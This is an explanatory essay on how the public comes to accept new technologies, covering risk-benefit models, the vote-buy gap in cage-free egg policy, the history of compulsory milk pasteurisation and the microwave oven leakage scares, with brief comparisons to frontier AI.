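# Perceived risk, perceived benefit and public acceptance of new technologies, from pasteurised milk to frontier AI

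## What it means for the public to accept a technology

Public acceptance of a technology means that ordinary people favour it or at least tolerate it. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied acceptance for more than half a century, in cases including nuclear power, wind farms, genetically modified crops and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Acceptance matters to companies and governments because a technology that specialists consider safe can still fail if people refuse to buy it, live near it or vote for it.

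Much of the evidence comes from food. In *Consumer Attitudes towards Food Preservation Methods*, Guzik, Szymkowiak and colleagues (2022) asked 405 food shoppers to rate ways of killing the microbes that spoil food or make people ill, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Pasteurisation averaged 4.98, high-pressure processing 4.05 and microwave preservation 2.61. The sample was not representative (74% were women), so the order matters more than the exact figures. The order is odd because most households own a microwave oven, while many people have never heard of high-pressure processing.

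### Three food processes and frontier AI

Pasteurisation heats food enough to kill harmful microbes without boiling it. European Union law requires dairies to hold milk at 72 °C or more for at least 15 seconds, or at 63 °C or more for at least 30 minutes. In *The efficacy and safety of high-pressure processing of food*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), Koutsoumanis, Alvarez-Ordóñez and colleagues (2022) expect this treatment to reduce the numbers of most types of dangerous bacteria in raw milk by a factor of more than ten billion.

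Microwaves are electromagnetic waves between about a millimetre and a metre long. They make ions and polar molecules such as water move inside food, and friction among the molecules produces heat, so the food warms throughout its volume instead of from the surface inwards. Factories use microwaves to cook, dry, thaw and pasteurise food. Guzik and colleagues note that this method is quick and preserves vitamins, but it can leave hot and cold spots.

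High-pressure processing (HPP) uses pressure instead of heat to kill bacteria, though not their spores, and hardly changes the taste of the food. Workers seal the food in its package, close it in a chamber and raise the pressure to between 4,000 and 6,000 bar, roughly 4,000 to 6,000 times the air pressure at sea level. They usually hold it there for one and a half to six minutes, while the food stays below 45 °C. EFSA's *High-pressure processing*, a short public summary, lists fruit juices, smoothies, sliced cooked meat and ready meals among the foods treated this way. Koutsoumanis and colleagues judged it almost certain that HPP adds no microbial safety concern beyond those of routine treatments. In milk, though, HPP is less effective than pasteurisation. The harshest setting in industrial use, 6,000 bar for six minutes, reduces the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* by a factor of about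 a million, and pasteurisation reduces it by much more.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the name when stronger ones appear. A single general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question, whereas a food process does one job. No rule defines a frontier model as precisely as heating at 72 °C for 15 seconds defines pasteurised milk.

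### The kinds of acceptance

Upham, Oltra and Boso (2015), in *Towards a cross-paradigmatic framework of the social acceptance of energy systems*, define acceptance as "a favourable or positive response" to a technology. They count attitudes, intentions, behaviour and use as responses, whether from a country, a town, a household or an organisation. Because the definition is so wide, two researchers can both report on "acceptance" when one has measured opinions and the other has measured sales.

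Scholars use "acceptance" and "acceptability" inconsistently. *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability* (Moesker, Pesch and Doorn, 2024) reviews widely cited papers on energy technologies and finds that some scholars reserve "acceptance" for actual, measurable use and "acceptability" for willingness beforehand. Other scholars treat the two words as synonyms. Ethicists often use "acceptability" to mean that a technology meets a moral standard, whatever people think of it. Moesker and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier work against confusing acceptance with support, since a village may put up with a wind farm that hardly anyone there wanted.

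It helps to keep four things apart. An attitude is how good or bad a person finds a technology, and the 1-to-7 ratings above are attitudes. A stated intention is what people say they would do. Guzik and colleagues measured this too, by showing respondents a photograph of ham, naming the method that had preserved it and asking how interested they would be in buying it. Purchase or use is what people actually do, and researchers can often read it from sales records without asking anyone. Political support is the backing that citizens give to a law or policy that permits, promotes or bans the technology. (Upham and colleagues use "political acceptance" more narrowly, for the position of governments, agencies and parties.)

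What people buy can differ from what they support politically. In November 2018, 61% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, compare that result with retail scanner data, in which cage-free eggs made up only 14% of the eggs that people consumed in a year. Many voters therefore appear to have supported banning eggs that they were buying themselves.

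Vukina and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a shopper who chooses cage-free eggs pays the price difference to change one dozen, while a voter who backs a ban accepts the same price difference to change what everybody buys. In their model, a person buys cage-free eggs only if the discomfort that one caged dozen causes her, measured in money, exceeds the price difference. She votes for the ban if that discomfort exceeds the price difference divided by the number of caged dozens the ban would remove, including her own. If cage-free eggs cost two dollars more a dozen and 999 other people in her district each buy a caged dozen, her discomfort must exceed two dollars per caged dozen for her to buy cage-free eggs, but only a fifth of a cent for her to vote for the ban.

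Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, studied the gap between how people vote and what they buy. In a laboratory, people used real money to choose between real snacks, some made with eggs from caged hens. Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop* that 80% of people voted differently from how they had shopped, which makes the gap hard to attribute to vegans and others who vote about eggs without buying any. The experiment did not support the public-good explanation that Vukina and colleagues favour. It gave some support to two other explanations, that shoppers wrongly believe they are already buying cage-free eggs and that people like to conform. The gap does not always appear. Vukina and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which consumers' private wish to avoid genetically modified food matched their willingness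 to ban it.

The cause is unsettled, but the California figures show that we cannot infer how people will vote from what they buy. For example, someone can use an AI system every day and still want the law to restrain the company that makes it.

### Perceived risk, perceived benefit and the trade-off model

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges a technology to be, regardless of the hazard specialists have measured. Perceived benefit is how useful the person judges it to be, for themselves or for society. People can make both judgments about a process they could not describe. The main components of perceived risk are how catastrophic a hazard feels (dread risk) and how new and hard to observe it seems (unknown risk).

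The simplest account of how the two judgments combine is the risk-benefit trade-off model:

V = a + b·B − c·R

V is valence, the overall positive or negative evaluation. B is perceived benefit and R is perceived risk, each rated on a numerical scale. The weight b is how much the evaluation rises when perceived benefit goes up by one point, and c is how much it falls when perceived risk goes up by one point. The constant a is the evaluation when B and R are both zero.

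In a hypothetical case, Anna and Ben both rate a microwave-treated ready meal 6 out of 10 for benefit and 4 out of 10 for risk. Both have a constant a of 0 and a benefit weight b of 0.7, but Anna's risk weight c is 0.5 and Ben's is 1.2. Anna's evaluation is therefore 0.7 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.2, which is mildly favourable, and Ben's is 0.7 × 6 − 1.2 × 4 = −0.6, which is mildly unfavourable. Their evaluations differ only because Ben gives risk more weight. A campaign that lowered both their risk ratings by one point would raise Ben's evaluation by 1.2 and Anna's by 0.5.

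Researchers estimate the weights by regression, which finds the values of a, b and c that best fit a set of ratings. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person rated 15 of the statements for risk, benefit and overall value. On standardised scales, the weight of benefit was about 0.7 and that of risk about 0.5, and together they explained 96% of the variation in value between statements. This is an unusually good fit for social science, partly because Brauner and colleagues fitted the equation to the mean rating of each statement, which averages out most of the disagreement between individuals. The equation therefore predicts very well which uses of AI Germans prefer overall, but it would be less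 accurate for any one person's views.

The weights can vary between groups. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compared AI experts with the general public and found that benefit carried about the same weight in both groups, while risk carried much less weight among the experts.

*Perception Gaps* (2024) suggests that experts may worry less about a technology because they know it better. For food, Bearth and Siegrist (2016), in *Are risk or benefit perceptions more important for public acceptance*, pooled 26 studies to find out whether perceived risk or perceived benefit matters more to acceptance. The strength of each perception's link to acceptance varied so much between studies that no single weighting of the two is likely to hold for every food technology.

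A more serious problem is that B and R are seldom independent. Brauner and colleagues' respondents tended to rate statements as less useful when they rated them as riskier, with a correlation of −0.52. People may be weighing risk against benefit, as the equation implies. Or they may start from a general liking or dislike and derive both ratings from it, in which case V determines B and R. A regression on ratings that people gave in a single sitting cannot distinguish between these explanations.

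### Awareness, use and long habit

Familiarity is not a term in the equation, though it could affect any of the terms. It can mean at least three things: awareness, which is having heard of a technology; use, which is having handled it or consumed what it makes; and long habit, which is having grown up with it as part of ordinary life.

Public awareness and experience differ across the three food processes. Many people have not heard of high-pressure processing (HPP). Microwave ovens are in daily use, but heating soup at home is not the same as buying ham that a factory has preserved with microwaves. People have long been used to pasteurised food and can buy it out of habit without being very aware of the process. *Consumer Perspectives on Processing Technologies for Organic Food* (Hüppe and Zander, 2021) reports on nine discussion groups with 84 buyers of organic food in Germany and Switzerland.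 When asked what processed food brought to mind, participants talked about additives, E-numbers and packaging waste, and rarely mentioned pasteurisation.

The survey by Guzik and colleagues only partly supports the common claim that people trust the familiar and fear the new. Shoppers rated the process they were used to highly, but they rated high-pressure processing, which is little known, above microwaving, even though they own microwave ovens. Preservatives, which most people know, scored even lower than microwaving. The rating for high-pressure processing should be treated with some caution, because respondents were given no explanation of the methods, so anyone who had never heard of it was responding only to the name.

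Frontier AI does not fit any of the three conditions neatly. People can get used to a chatbot while the company replaces the model behind it, so a familiar product can run on new technology.

### Qualities a buyer cannot check

Shoppers can see the price of milk before they buy it and judge its taste afterwards, but they cannot easily tell whether the dairy killed the bacteria. If they stay well, the milk may have been clean to begin with, and if they fall ill two days later, something else they ate may be the cause. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers have to take some of its qualities on trust even after using it. *Perception of new technologies in the food sector* applies the term to industrially produced food and adds that full labelling does not remove the problem, since consumers still need experts to explain what the label implies.

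Many shoppers do not read the label. Guzik and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which consumers called the processing method the most important attribute of a product, yet looked for it less than for anything else on the packet. Hüppe and Zander's participants wanted to hear what a process was good for and had little interest in technical detail.

Observability is the extent to which ordinary people can see for themselves what a technology does and whether it has worked safely. It can vary even within one appliance. Someone using a microwave oven can see that soup is steaming, but not that a ready meal has a cold spot in the middle.

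Specialists can sometimes check what buyers cannot. Raw milk contains an enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, that proper pasteurisation destroys, so if a laboratory finds the enzyme still active, the milk was not heated enough. However, the enzyme withstands pressure fairly well, and Koutsoumanis and colleagues found no other component of milk that could yet serve as a test of high-pressure processing (HPP) under industrial conditions. Even inspectors therefore have to rely more on evidence about the process itself when milk is pressure-treated.

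Users of frontier AI can check some of its work directly, such as whether a program runs or a letter reads well. A long run of good answers is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a situation they have never tested. Their perception of risk in such situations depends largely on whom they trust, so two people with the same experience of a technology can perceive its risk very differently.

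## How pasteurised milk went from disputed novelty to everyday food

In March 1907, about forty-five years after Louis Pasteur first tested his heating process, the magazine *The Outlook* asked its New York readers, "Should the city cook its milk?" (*The Lingering Heat over Pasteurized Milk*, Distillations, 2009). Pasteur had been trying to save French wine and never experimented with milk. According to *White Poison?* (Atkins, 1992), a history of milk and disease in Britain, nobody advocated pasteurising milk until 1886. Shoppers now rate pasteurisation above high-pressure and microwave processing, but in 1907 it was unfamiliar, and some of its firmest opponents were doctors.

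### What city milk carried

In the 1850s much of London's milk came from cows that lived in the city. Railways then opened the market to distant farms, and more than 24 hours could pass between milking and drinking. From the 1870s dealers added preservatives such as boracic acid, which delayed souring but did not kill harmful bacteria, so buyers lost one of the few warnings they could taste.

In 1899 bacteriologists examined 50 samples of milk from the London district of St Pancras and found only 32% normal. Another 24% had traces of pus, and 10% contained tubercle bacilli, the bacteria that cause tuberculosis. Health officers also traced epidemics to particular dairies. In 1870 one of them, E. Ballard, found that everyone who caught typhoid in a Holloway outbreak had drunk milk from the same dairy. Many of the victims lived in the best houses of the parish, because richer families drank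 more milk.

Typhoid was also the main milk-borne disease in the United States. Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers (2026), in *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality*, report that it accounted for nearly 80% of the milk-borne outbreaks that investigators traced between 1906 and 1926. A milker who carried typhoid without symptoms might contaminate the milk, or a dealer might rinse his cans in a polluted stream, so even a dairy with healthy cows could sell dangerous milk.

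People did catch tuberculosis from cows' milk. Atkins (2000), in *Milk consumption and tuberculosis in Britain, 1850-1950*, compiled the results of 178,189 tests on British milk between 1896 and 1937, and 7.8% of the samples contained the bacilli. He estimated that the cattle form of the disease killed at least half a million people in Britain between 1850 and 1950, mostly young children. His later estimate, for 1850 to 1960, is at least 800,000. Both figures are rough because doctors often confused tuberculosis with other causes of death. Scientists also disagreed about the danger. In 1901 Robert Koch, who had discovered the bacillus, announced that the cattle form posed no threat to humans, and a Royal Commission needed years of experiments to show that he was wrong.

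### Milk depots and certified milk

Works in Progress' *Making American milk safe* describes two American campaigners who had both lost children to infected milk but disagreed about how to make it safe. Henry Coit, a New Jersey doctor, wanted clean raw milk. From 1893 he organised volunteer doctors to visit dairies and certify those with healthy cows, good fodder, clean sheds and cold storage. In the same year Nathan Straus, a co-owner of the department store Macy's, opened depots that sold pasteurised milk below cost and gave it free to poor families. By 1920 he had set up 297 of them in 36 cities.

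Straus hoped people would stop thinking of pasteurised milk as inferior once they tried it. His stand in New York's City Hall Park advertised it in four languages at a cent a glass, and in 1894 a reporter saw customers shoving one another to get to the milk. The stand sold out twice a day. But its popularity is weak evidence that people trusted pasteurisation, since many customers may have just wanted a cheap, ice-cold drink.

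Certified milk remained a luxury, costing American families nearly twice as much as other milk. The price difference was even greater in Britain, which set up official grades of its own. Atkins (2007), in *Le concept de lait sain en Grande-Bretagne et sa mise en œuvre*, gives the retail price of certified milk in the winter of 1926–27 as 5 shillings and 4 pence a gallon, against 2 shillings and 4 pence for ordinary milk. Certified milk made up about 0.3% of British milk consumption.

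English towns opened milk depots too, starting in 1899 with St Helens, which modelled its depot on one in Normandy. The largest scheme, in Liverpool, supplied 16,000 babies in the early 1900s. But depots were expensive to run, and three of the first thirteen closed before the First World War. Their primitive equipment also made the milk harder to digest, so some of the complaints about heated milk were justified.

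### The objections and who made them

Many children's doctors thought that heating made milk less nourishing. They were partly right, since pasteurisation destroys about a fifth of the vitamin C in milk. Some critics blamed it for scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, and American health officials responded by recommending oranges. Critics also said that heating destroyed useful enzymes and gave milk a cooked taste, and producers shared the worry about taste.

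Other objectors believed that heat killed something in milk that no chemist could measure. Atkins (2017), in *The long genealogy of quality in the British drinking-milk sector*, names two such groups: vitalists, who thought that living things contain a special life force, and eugenicists, who feared for the vigour of the nation. Some warned that pasteurised milk would lower the birth rate. Opponents sometimes contradicted one another. Some denied that raw milk caused tuberculosis, while others said that preventing children from catching the cattle form of the disease would lead to more lung tuberculosis in adults.

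Coit's main complaint was that pasteurisation made "dirty milk clean". If dairies could heat the milk afterwards, farmers would have less reason to wash their hands or replace sick cows. Some public health officials shared this worry, and there was evidence for it. In Britain in 1917, nearly 10% of liquid milk by value was pasteurised because it was stale and about to turn sour. A London Medical Officer of Health proposed treating milk like water. Cities keep the land around a reservoir clean and still filter the water, so dairies could keep their cows clean and still heat the milk.

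Heating milk cost little, less than half a cent a gallon in the United States in 1922, but small dealers had to buy the equipment or leave the trade. In June 1909 the *Chicago Tribune* reported, under the headline "Cook Milk? Many Fight It", that butter and cheese traders had joined milk dealers in protesting against compulsory pasteurisation (reprinted in Klockars, 2009, *Friday Flashback*). Some dealers went to court over a 1912 Chicago ordinance. According to Justice Dunn's opinion, they complained that more than 1,200 people in the business would together lose $35,000 a day if they could not sell milk on the day after they had pasteurised it.

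Even people with no stake in pasteurisation had reason to doubt it. Between 1890 and 1927, scientists published more than 30 reports on how to kill tuberculosis bacteria in milk, each giving a different temperature and heating time. A cautious buyer in 1910 could accept that heat killed germs and still wonder whether the local dairy heated its milk enough.

### Compulsory pasteurisation in American cities

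In 1908 Chicago became the first American city known to have required pasteurisation by law, but only for milk from herds that failed a tuberculosis test. Farmers had to test their cows with tuberculin, which makes the skin of an infected animal swell. Illinois, which faced slaughtering up to a quarter of its cattle and compensating their owners, soon banned the testing requirement. Such quarrels were common. Smith-Howard's *Setting Standards for Milk* describes fierce disputes over how to judge the safety of milk and which level of government should protect it.

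Chicago tried again in 1912 with a system of grades. Lower-grade milk had to be pasteurised from 1914, and dairies were soon pasteurising about 85% of the city's supply. They reached nearly 100% in 1916, after outbreaks of polio and of foot-and-mouth disease in cattle prompted the city to act. *Pure Milk Is Better Than Purified Milk* (2007), a study of those eight years, finds that pasteurisation had few outspoken political supporters in Chicago. It gradually became city policy under the influence of interest groups, state law and the routines of different organisations.

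In New York, almost no milk was pasteurised in 1905, about 60% was by the mid-1910s, and all of it was by 1917. Accounts differ on whether the city first required pasteurisation in 1910 or 1912, but they agree that stricter rules were in place in 1914. Boston's dairies were pasteurising more than 80% of the city's milk in 1915, before Boston had passed any ordinance.

A national survey in 1936 found that pasteurisation had spread widely but unevenly. Dairies pasteurised over 97% of the milk in cities of more than half a million people, but only about a quarter in towns of one to two thousand. The survey found 135 cities where all milk was pasteurised. An ordinance required this in 65 of them, and in the other 70 dairies did it without a legal requirement.

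### Britain's slower course

British dairies sold a little heat-treated milk from the 1880s, but its extra cost and disputes over its nutritional value limited demand. Demand rose after 1911, when a Royal Commission blamed infected milk for some types of tuberculosis. By 1921 London's dairies were heating about half of the capital's milk, largely to make it last longer. One contemporary remarked cynically that the real purpose was to preserve old milk.

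Elsewhere in Britain the change took another generation. Parliament discussed a milk bill in 1909, passed an act in 1914 and then postponed action until 1925. Most milk producers were small farmers who could not afford to replace infected herds, and the farming lobby was strong enough to resist measures that threatened them. The delay was more dangerous in Britain than on the continent, where people more often boiled their milk at home. The war gave the government a chance to impose controls on milk quality that the industry had opposed in the 1930s. Even so, the junior food minister Edith Summerskill told the Commons in November 1945 that pasteurisation was not compulsory in any area (Hansard, 1945).

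By the 1950s, dairies were heat-treating the vast majority of British milk. In 1960 the authorities declared that the risk of catching tuberculosis from cattle had gone. Pasteurisation contributed to this, as did a campaign that began in 1950 to clear the disease from herds, area by area. England and Wales did not ban shops from selling raw milk until 1985. Sweden was also slow. Lee's *Pastöriseringens försenade triumf* ("The delayed triumph of pasteurisation") traces a Swedish debate that began in the 1880s and ended only in 1939, with a law making pasteurisation compulsory.

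### How many deaths pasteurisation prevented

New York's infant mortality fell from 28.8% in 1880 to 6.6% in 1923, while pasteurised milk went from a curiosity to the only kind on sale. The city also improved its sanitation in those years, so the two figures alone cannot show how much pasteurisation contributed.

Feigenbaum and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of pasteurisation by comparing death rates before and after each city's pasteurisation ordinance with death rates in cities that had no ordinance or had pasteurised less of their milk. They allowed for lasting differences between cities and for changes that affected all cities in the same year. They estimated that an ordinance made the combined death rate from typhoid, scarlet fever and tuberculosis outside the lungs 16% lower than it would otherwise have been (−0.173 on a natural logarithmic scale). For typhoid alone, the estimated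 reduction was 34% (−0.416).

There is strong evidence that the milk ordinances saved lives, and Feigenbaum and colleagues estimate that they saved 800 to 1,200 a year. Cleaner water could also have reduced deaths, because cities were filtering and chlorinating their supplies in the same decades. But the fall in typhoid hardly changed when Feigenbaum and colleagues left out cities that had done so within seven years of their milk ordinance. Deaths from scarlet fever and tuberculosis, which do not spread through water, fell by about 25%.

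Infants seem to account for few of those lives. Feigenbaum and colleagues found no clear fall after the ordinances in infant mortality or in deaths from diarrhoea among children under two. They suggest this is because parents were already boiling milk, buying it pasteurised or getting it from a depot. In support, they found that infant mortality fell as the share of pasteurised milk in a city rose, with or without an ordinance. This is only a correlation, and cities whose dairies chose to pasteurise early may also have been improving in other ways that kept babies alive.

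Historians of Britain disagree more sharply about how much safer milk reduced infant deaths. M. W. Beaver argued in 1973 that it was the main reason they fell after 1900. Robert Woods and two colleagues replied in 1989 that most babies were breastfed, and that poverty, crowded housing, sanitation and falling family size mattered far more. Atkins takes a position between them. Infant deaths were falling well before most people could buy safe milk, which counts against Beaver's argument. But Atkins thinks Woods and his colleagues overlooked the minority of babies who did drink cow's milk. In health officers' records from 1894 to 1912, 14% of healthy infants were fed only artificial food, including cow's milk and condensed milk, compared with 49% of infants who had died. Poverty and illness may explain some of that difference, because a sick or malnourished mother often could not breastfeed.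 If Atkins is right, dirty milk kept infant mortality high for longer than necessary, and pasteurisation came too late to explain most of the early fall in deaths.

### How the phosphatase test works

Inspectors of raw milk had no quick and reliable way to find dangerous germs. They could count bacteria in general, but even those counts were unreliable. In 1934 a sceptic sent samples of the same litre of milk to three laboratories, and their counts ranged from 9,270 to 3,400,000 bacteria per millilitre.

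The alkaline phosphatase test, which chemists developed in the 1930s, avoids the problem by checking the heating instead of the germs. Alkaline phosphatase is an enzyme in raw milk that breaks down at about the same combination of temperature and time that kills *Coxiella burnetii*, the cause of Q fever and the most heat-resistant disease germ in milk. Its absence therefore shows that the milk was hot enough for long enough. To test for the enzyme, a laboratory adds a chemical that produces a colour when the enzyme splits it, either directly or after a further step. If the colour appears, some of the enzyme has survived, so the dairy heated the milk too little or let raw milk leak into it afterwards.

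The test is sensitive. The Medical Officer of Health for Malden & Coombe, in suburban London, explained that milk would fail if it was heated to just 1½°F (less than 1°C) below the required 145°F, or held at the right temperature for 20 minutes instead of 30. In one report, 2 of 170 samples failed. The test cannot detect germs that enter the milk after heating, so dairies still have to handle the milk cleanly.

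The same test is useless for milk treated with high pressure. *Advice on the suitability of alternatives for pasteurisation* (2017), from the Netherlands Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority, considers whether dairies could use pressure in place of heat. The enzyme withstands pressure, so well-treated milk still gives the result that would fail pasteurised milk. Raising the pressure until the enzyme broke down would make no sense, since the enzyme is harmless and its survival under pressure does not show which germs have died.

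The Dutch officials concluded that pressure-treated milk could be as safe as pasteurised milk if the producer proved that the chosen pressure, time and temperature killed every relevant germ, especially certain dangerous strains of *E. coli* that resist pressure. They also suggested adopting a standard used for drinking water, which allows no more than one mild illness a year for every 10,000 regular consumers. A regular consumer drinks about 200 litres of milk a year, so the standard would allow one mild illness per two million litres. Laboratories could not check this by sampling bottles, so a producer would have to demonstrate it through experiments on the process. In 2017, European law allowed only raw or heat-treated drinking milk on the market, so producers could not sell pressure-treated milk even with this evidence.

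### Compulsion, benefit, inspection and habit

The evidence on why people stopped objecting to pasteurised milk is mostly about what dairies sold and what campaigners said, because opinion polls hardly existed before the mid-1930s. It shows people's use of pasteurised milk much better than their attitudes towards it.

Pasteurised milk could become widespread without compulsion. Seventy American cities reached full pasteurisation without a mandate for all milk. Gallant, writing for the Arrell Food Institute, a Canadian research centre, notes that more than 90% of the milk Canadians drank was pasteurised by 1964, although only two provinces had made pasteurisation compulsory before the national requirement of 1991. Where there was a law, it mattered most for the last part of the supply. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimate that an ordinance raised a city's pasteurisation rate by 15 to 18 percentage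 points. Because a mandate removes the alternative, people who drank pasteurised milk under one may have trusted it or may have had no choice.

Pasteurisation had a large health benefit, but it was hard for households to see because they could not tell when they had avoided typhoid. Longer shelf life was easier to notice, and dealers gained from it directly. This gave London dealers a reason to pasteurise milk whether or not their customers had asked for it, which may be the simplest explanation of why pasteurisation spread before the law required it or the public was enthusiastic about it.

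Inspection itself made milk safer. Komisarow (2017), in *Public health regulation and mortality*, found that when American cities began to inspect dairy farms, deaths from diarrhoea among one-year-olds fell by 14%. The Cato Institute's *Safeguarding Consumers through Minimum Quality Standards* links milk inspections to a 12% fall in deaths from water-borne diseases after five years, probably because dealers became less willing to dilute milk with dirty water. It is less clear whether inspection also made people trust pasteurisation. The phosphatase test cannot have started the public's acceptance of pasteurisation, because New York, Chicago and half of London had adopted pasteurisation before the test existed. It could have helped maintain trust afterwards by catching careless dairies before their customers fell ill.

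People in much of Britain came to think well of milk before it was safe. By the 1930s it was seen as a clean and healthy food, thanks partly to a long publicity campaign by the National Clean Milk Society. Yet tests in several large cities found tuberculosis in at least as large a share of milk samples in 1930 as at the start of the century, and a committee reported in 1934 that at least 40% of dairy cows were infected.

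Habit is the hardest of the four to isolate in countries where nearly everyone grew up with pasteurised milk. In northern Uganda, by contrast, about 60% of the milk produced is sold and consumed raw. Okello, Odongo and Ongeng (2022), in *Consumers fear for novel food processing technologies*, interviewed 400 people in the cities of Gulu and Lira in 2018, and a third had never consumed packaged pasteurised or ultra-heat-treated milk. Those who saw more risk in new food technologies were less likely to consume it, with each extra point on the risk score associated with a probability about 9.5 percentage points lower. More educated people were also less likely to consume it, which does not fit the idea that distrust comes from ignorance. Okello and colleagues describe the respondents as highly fearful of food technology, although the average score was 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, barely above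 the midpoint. The survey does not show whether fear keeps people from drinking processed milk or whether people fear it because they have never drunk it. Still, pasteurisation can evidently seem new more than a century after its invention in a place where people usually drink raw milk.

### The return of raw milk

Some people in countries that pasteurise nearly all their milk now seek out raw milk, for reasons Coit would have recognised. They say it tastes better and is more nutritious, and some believe it strengthens the immune system or relieves asthma. In *ARMM's Pasteurisation and food safety, then and now*, a campaigning group argues that large dairies promoted pasteurisation because it let them accept milk from unhygienic farms. This is partly fair, since dealers did heat stale milk so that they could sell it, but it does not show that raw milk from a clean farm is safe. The Dutch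 officials found no scientific evidence that raw milk is healthier than pasteurised milk, and they judged the risk of infection from raw milk considerable. *Campylobacter*, *Salmonella* and *Listeria* have replaced typhoid as the main concerns.

In March 2024, American authorities confirmed that the H5N1 bird flu virus had infected dairy cows, which added another reason to pasteurise milk. Infected cows can shed large amounts of the virus in their milk even if the milking shed is clean, and pasteurisation inactivates it.

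People who want raw milk can still buy it legally in some places. In 1987 the United States banned interstate sales of raw milk for drinking, but each state decides whether to allow sales within its borders. European Union law lets each member country allow or forbid sales. Where the law restricts raw milk, some people get it in other ways.

Medeiros and LeJeune (2016), in *Why Do Consumers Drink Unpasteurized Milk?*, surveyed 81 urban and rural Americans to compare raw-milk drinkers with other people. The groups differed in their knowledge of food safety, but also in their politics, anger, trust in institutions and reliance on the media and people close to them. The sample was small and the study preliminary. If larger studies confirm these findings, explaining how heat kills bacteria will persuade only some raw-milk drinkers, because others distrust the institutions giving the explanation.

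## Microwave ovens and irradiated food after 1945

Pasteurisation works by heat, which anyone who has boiled milk can understand. After the Second World War, manufacturers began to treat food with radiation in two very different ways. Microwave ovens heat food with waves similar to radio waves, and about 95% of American homes now use them. Irradiation plants kill microbes with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. About 60 countries permit irradiation, but companies in the Americas have used it mainly on spices.

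Many people thought of microwave ovens and irradiated food as nuclear. *The Other Kitchen Debate* (Gamber, 2022), a history of the microwave oven in Cold War America, quotes an executive of the oven maker Litton who complained that the public did not distinguish microwaves from X-rays and nuclear radiation. In one survey, 45.9% of respondents thought irradiated food was radioactive.

### What each kind of radiation does to food

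Microwaves are electromagnetic waves, like visible light, X-rays and gamma rays. These waves deliver energy in packets, and a microwave packet has far too little energy to knock an electron out of an atom. Microwaves can only make molecules move, which heats the food. This leaves the atoms unchanged, so the food does not become radioactive, according to *Microwave Ovens*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The microwaves disappear when the oven switches off.

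Gamma rays, X-rays and fast electrons carry enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which is why physicists call them ionising radiation. They break chemical bonds, including those in a microbe's DNA, and a microbe with badly damaged DNA cannot multiply. In 1983 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, accepted that doses of up to 10 kilograys were safe. A dose of 10 kilograys delivers 10,000 joules per kilogram of food, enough to warm water by only about 2.4 °C, so an irradiation plant can treat raw meat or fruit in its package without cooking it.

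Irradiation does not make food radioactive either, because the rays used on food are too weak to make atomic nuclei unstable. It does destroy some vitamins. Maherani, Hossain and colleagues (2016), in *World Market Development and Consumer Acceptance of Irradiation Technology*, judge that the nutrient losses are often much smaller than those from canning, drying or heat pasteurisation.

### The first ovens and the leakage scares

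When the war ended, demand for radar tubes collapsed and the companies that made them looked for other uses. Osepchuk (1984), in *A History of Microwave Heating Applications*, credits Raytheon, where he worked as a researcher, with most of the early interest in cooking. Raytheon brought out the first commercial microwave oven, the Radarange, in 1947. Liegey (2000), in *Hedonic Quality Adjustment Methods For Microwave Ovens In the U.S. CPI*, reports that it cost between $2,000 and $3,000 and sold mostly to businesses. The Tappan Stove Company offered a home model for $1,300 in 1955, but few families had the money or the space. In 1967 Raytheon's subsidiary Amana introduced a $495 oven that fitted on a kitchen counter.

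Strong microwaves can burn skin and damage eyes, and the early ovens leaked. In 1968 newspapers reported leaks from ovens that the military had bought for the Walter Reed Army Medical Center, many of them with faulty door locks. Radio-Electronics' *New Radiation Standards Set* (1969) reported that 24 of 30 ovens at one medical centre leaked potentially hazardous radiation. By then Congress had passed the Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act, largely because of X-rays from colour televisions and medical equipment. In 1969 government scientists tested a random sample of microwave ovens, and about a third leaked more than the limit they were proposing. Further tests in 1970 cleared most models, and the leaks were blamed on poor maintenance.

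Under the limit that came into force in 1971, a new oven could leak no more than 1 milliwatt per square centimetre, measured about 5 centimetres from its surface, and an oven in use could leak no more than 5 milliwatts. The leak weakens with the square of the distance, so at 50 centimetres it is about a hundredth as strong as at 5 centimetres. Someone standing half a metre from an oven leaking at the higher limit would receive about 0.05 milliwatts per square centimetre.

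In April 1973 the magazine *Consumer Reports* tested a selection of microwave ovens and declared all of them "not recommended". They all had stickers certifying that they met the federal standard, and all leaked a little radiation. They leaked more when testers trapped paper towels in the door or ran them empty, as careless users might. The magazine's main objection was that nobody had shown what level was safe. It added that the American limit was 500 times the level permitted in the Soviet bloc. This comparison was misleading, because the American rule limited the radiation leaving an oven, while the Soviet rule limited the radiation reaching a person. At about four feet, a leak at the American limit would have weakened to roughly the Soviet limit for workers. Cooks often stand closer than that, though, so this calculation did not remove the worry.

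The Senate held hearings on radiation that spring. John Villforth, whose Bureau of Radiological Health enforced the standard, defended it but admitted that nobody in the United States had studied the long-term effects of weak microwaves. Osepchuk, speaking for the appliance makers, compared the hazard to getting a tan from moonlight.

The magazine's publisher, Consumers Union, also petitioned for a warning label, and from the autumn of 1975 most new ovens had to carry one. The label warned owners not to run the oven if something was caught in the door, or if the door was damaged or did not close properly. Consumers Union tested 16 more models for *Is Microwave Leakage Hazardous?* (1976). None leaked more than half a milliwatt under the official test conditions. With paper towels in the door, one exceeded 20 milliwatts, the most the meter could measure, and the others reached little more than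 5. The door seals and safety switches had improved, but Consumers Union still could not say whether any oven was free of radiation hazards.

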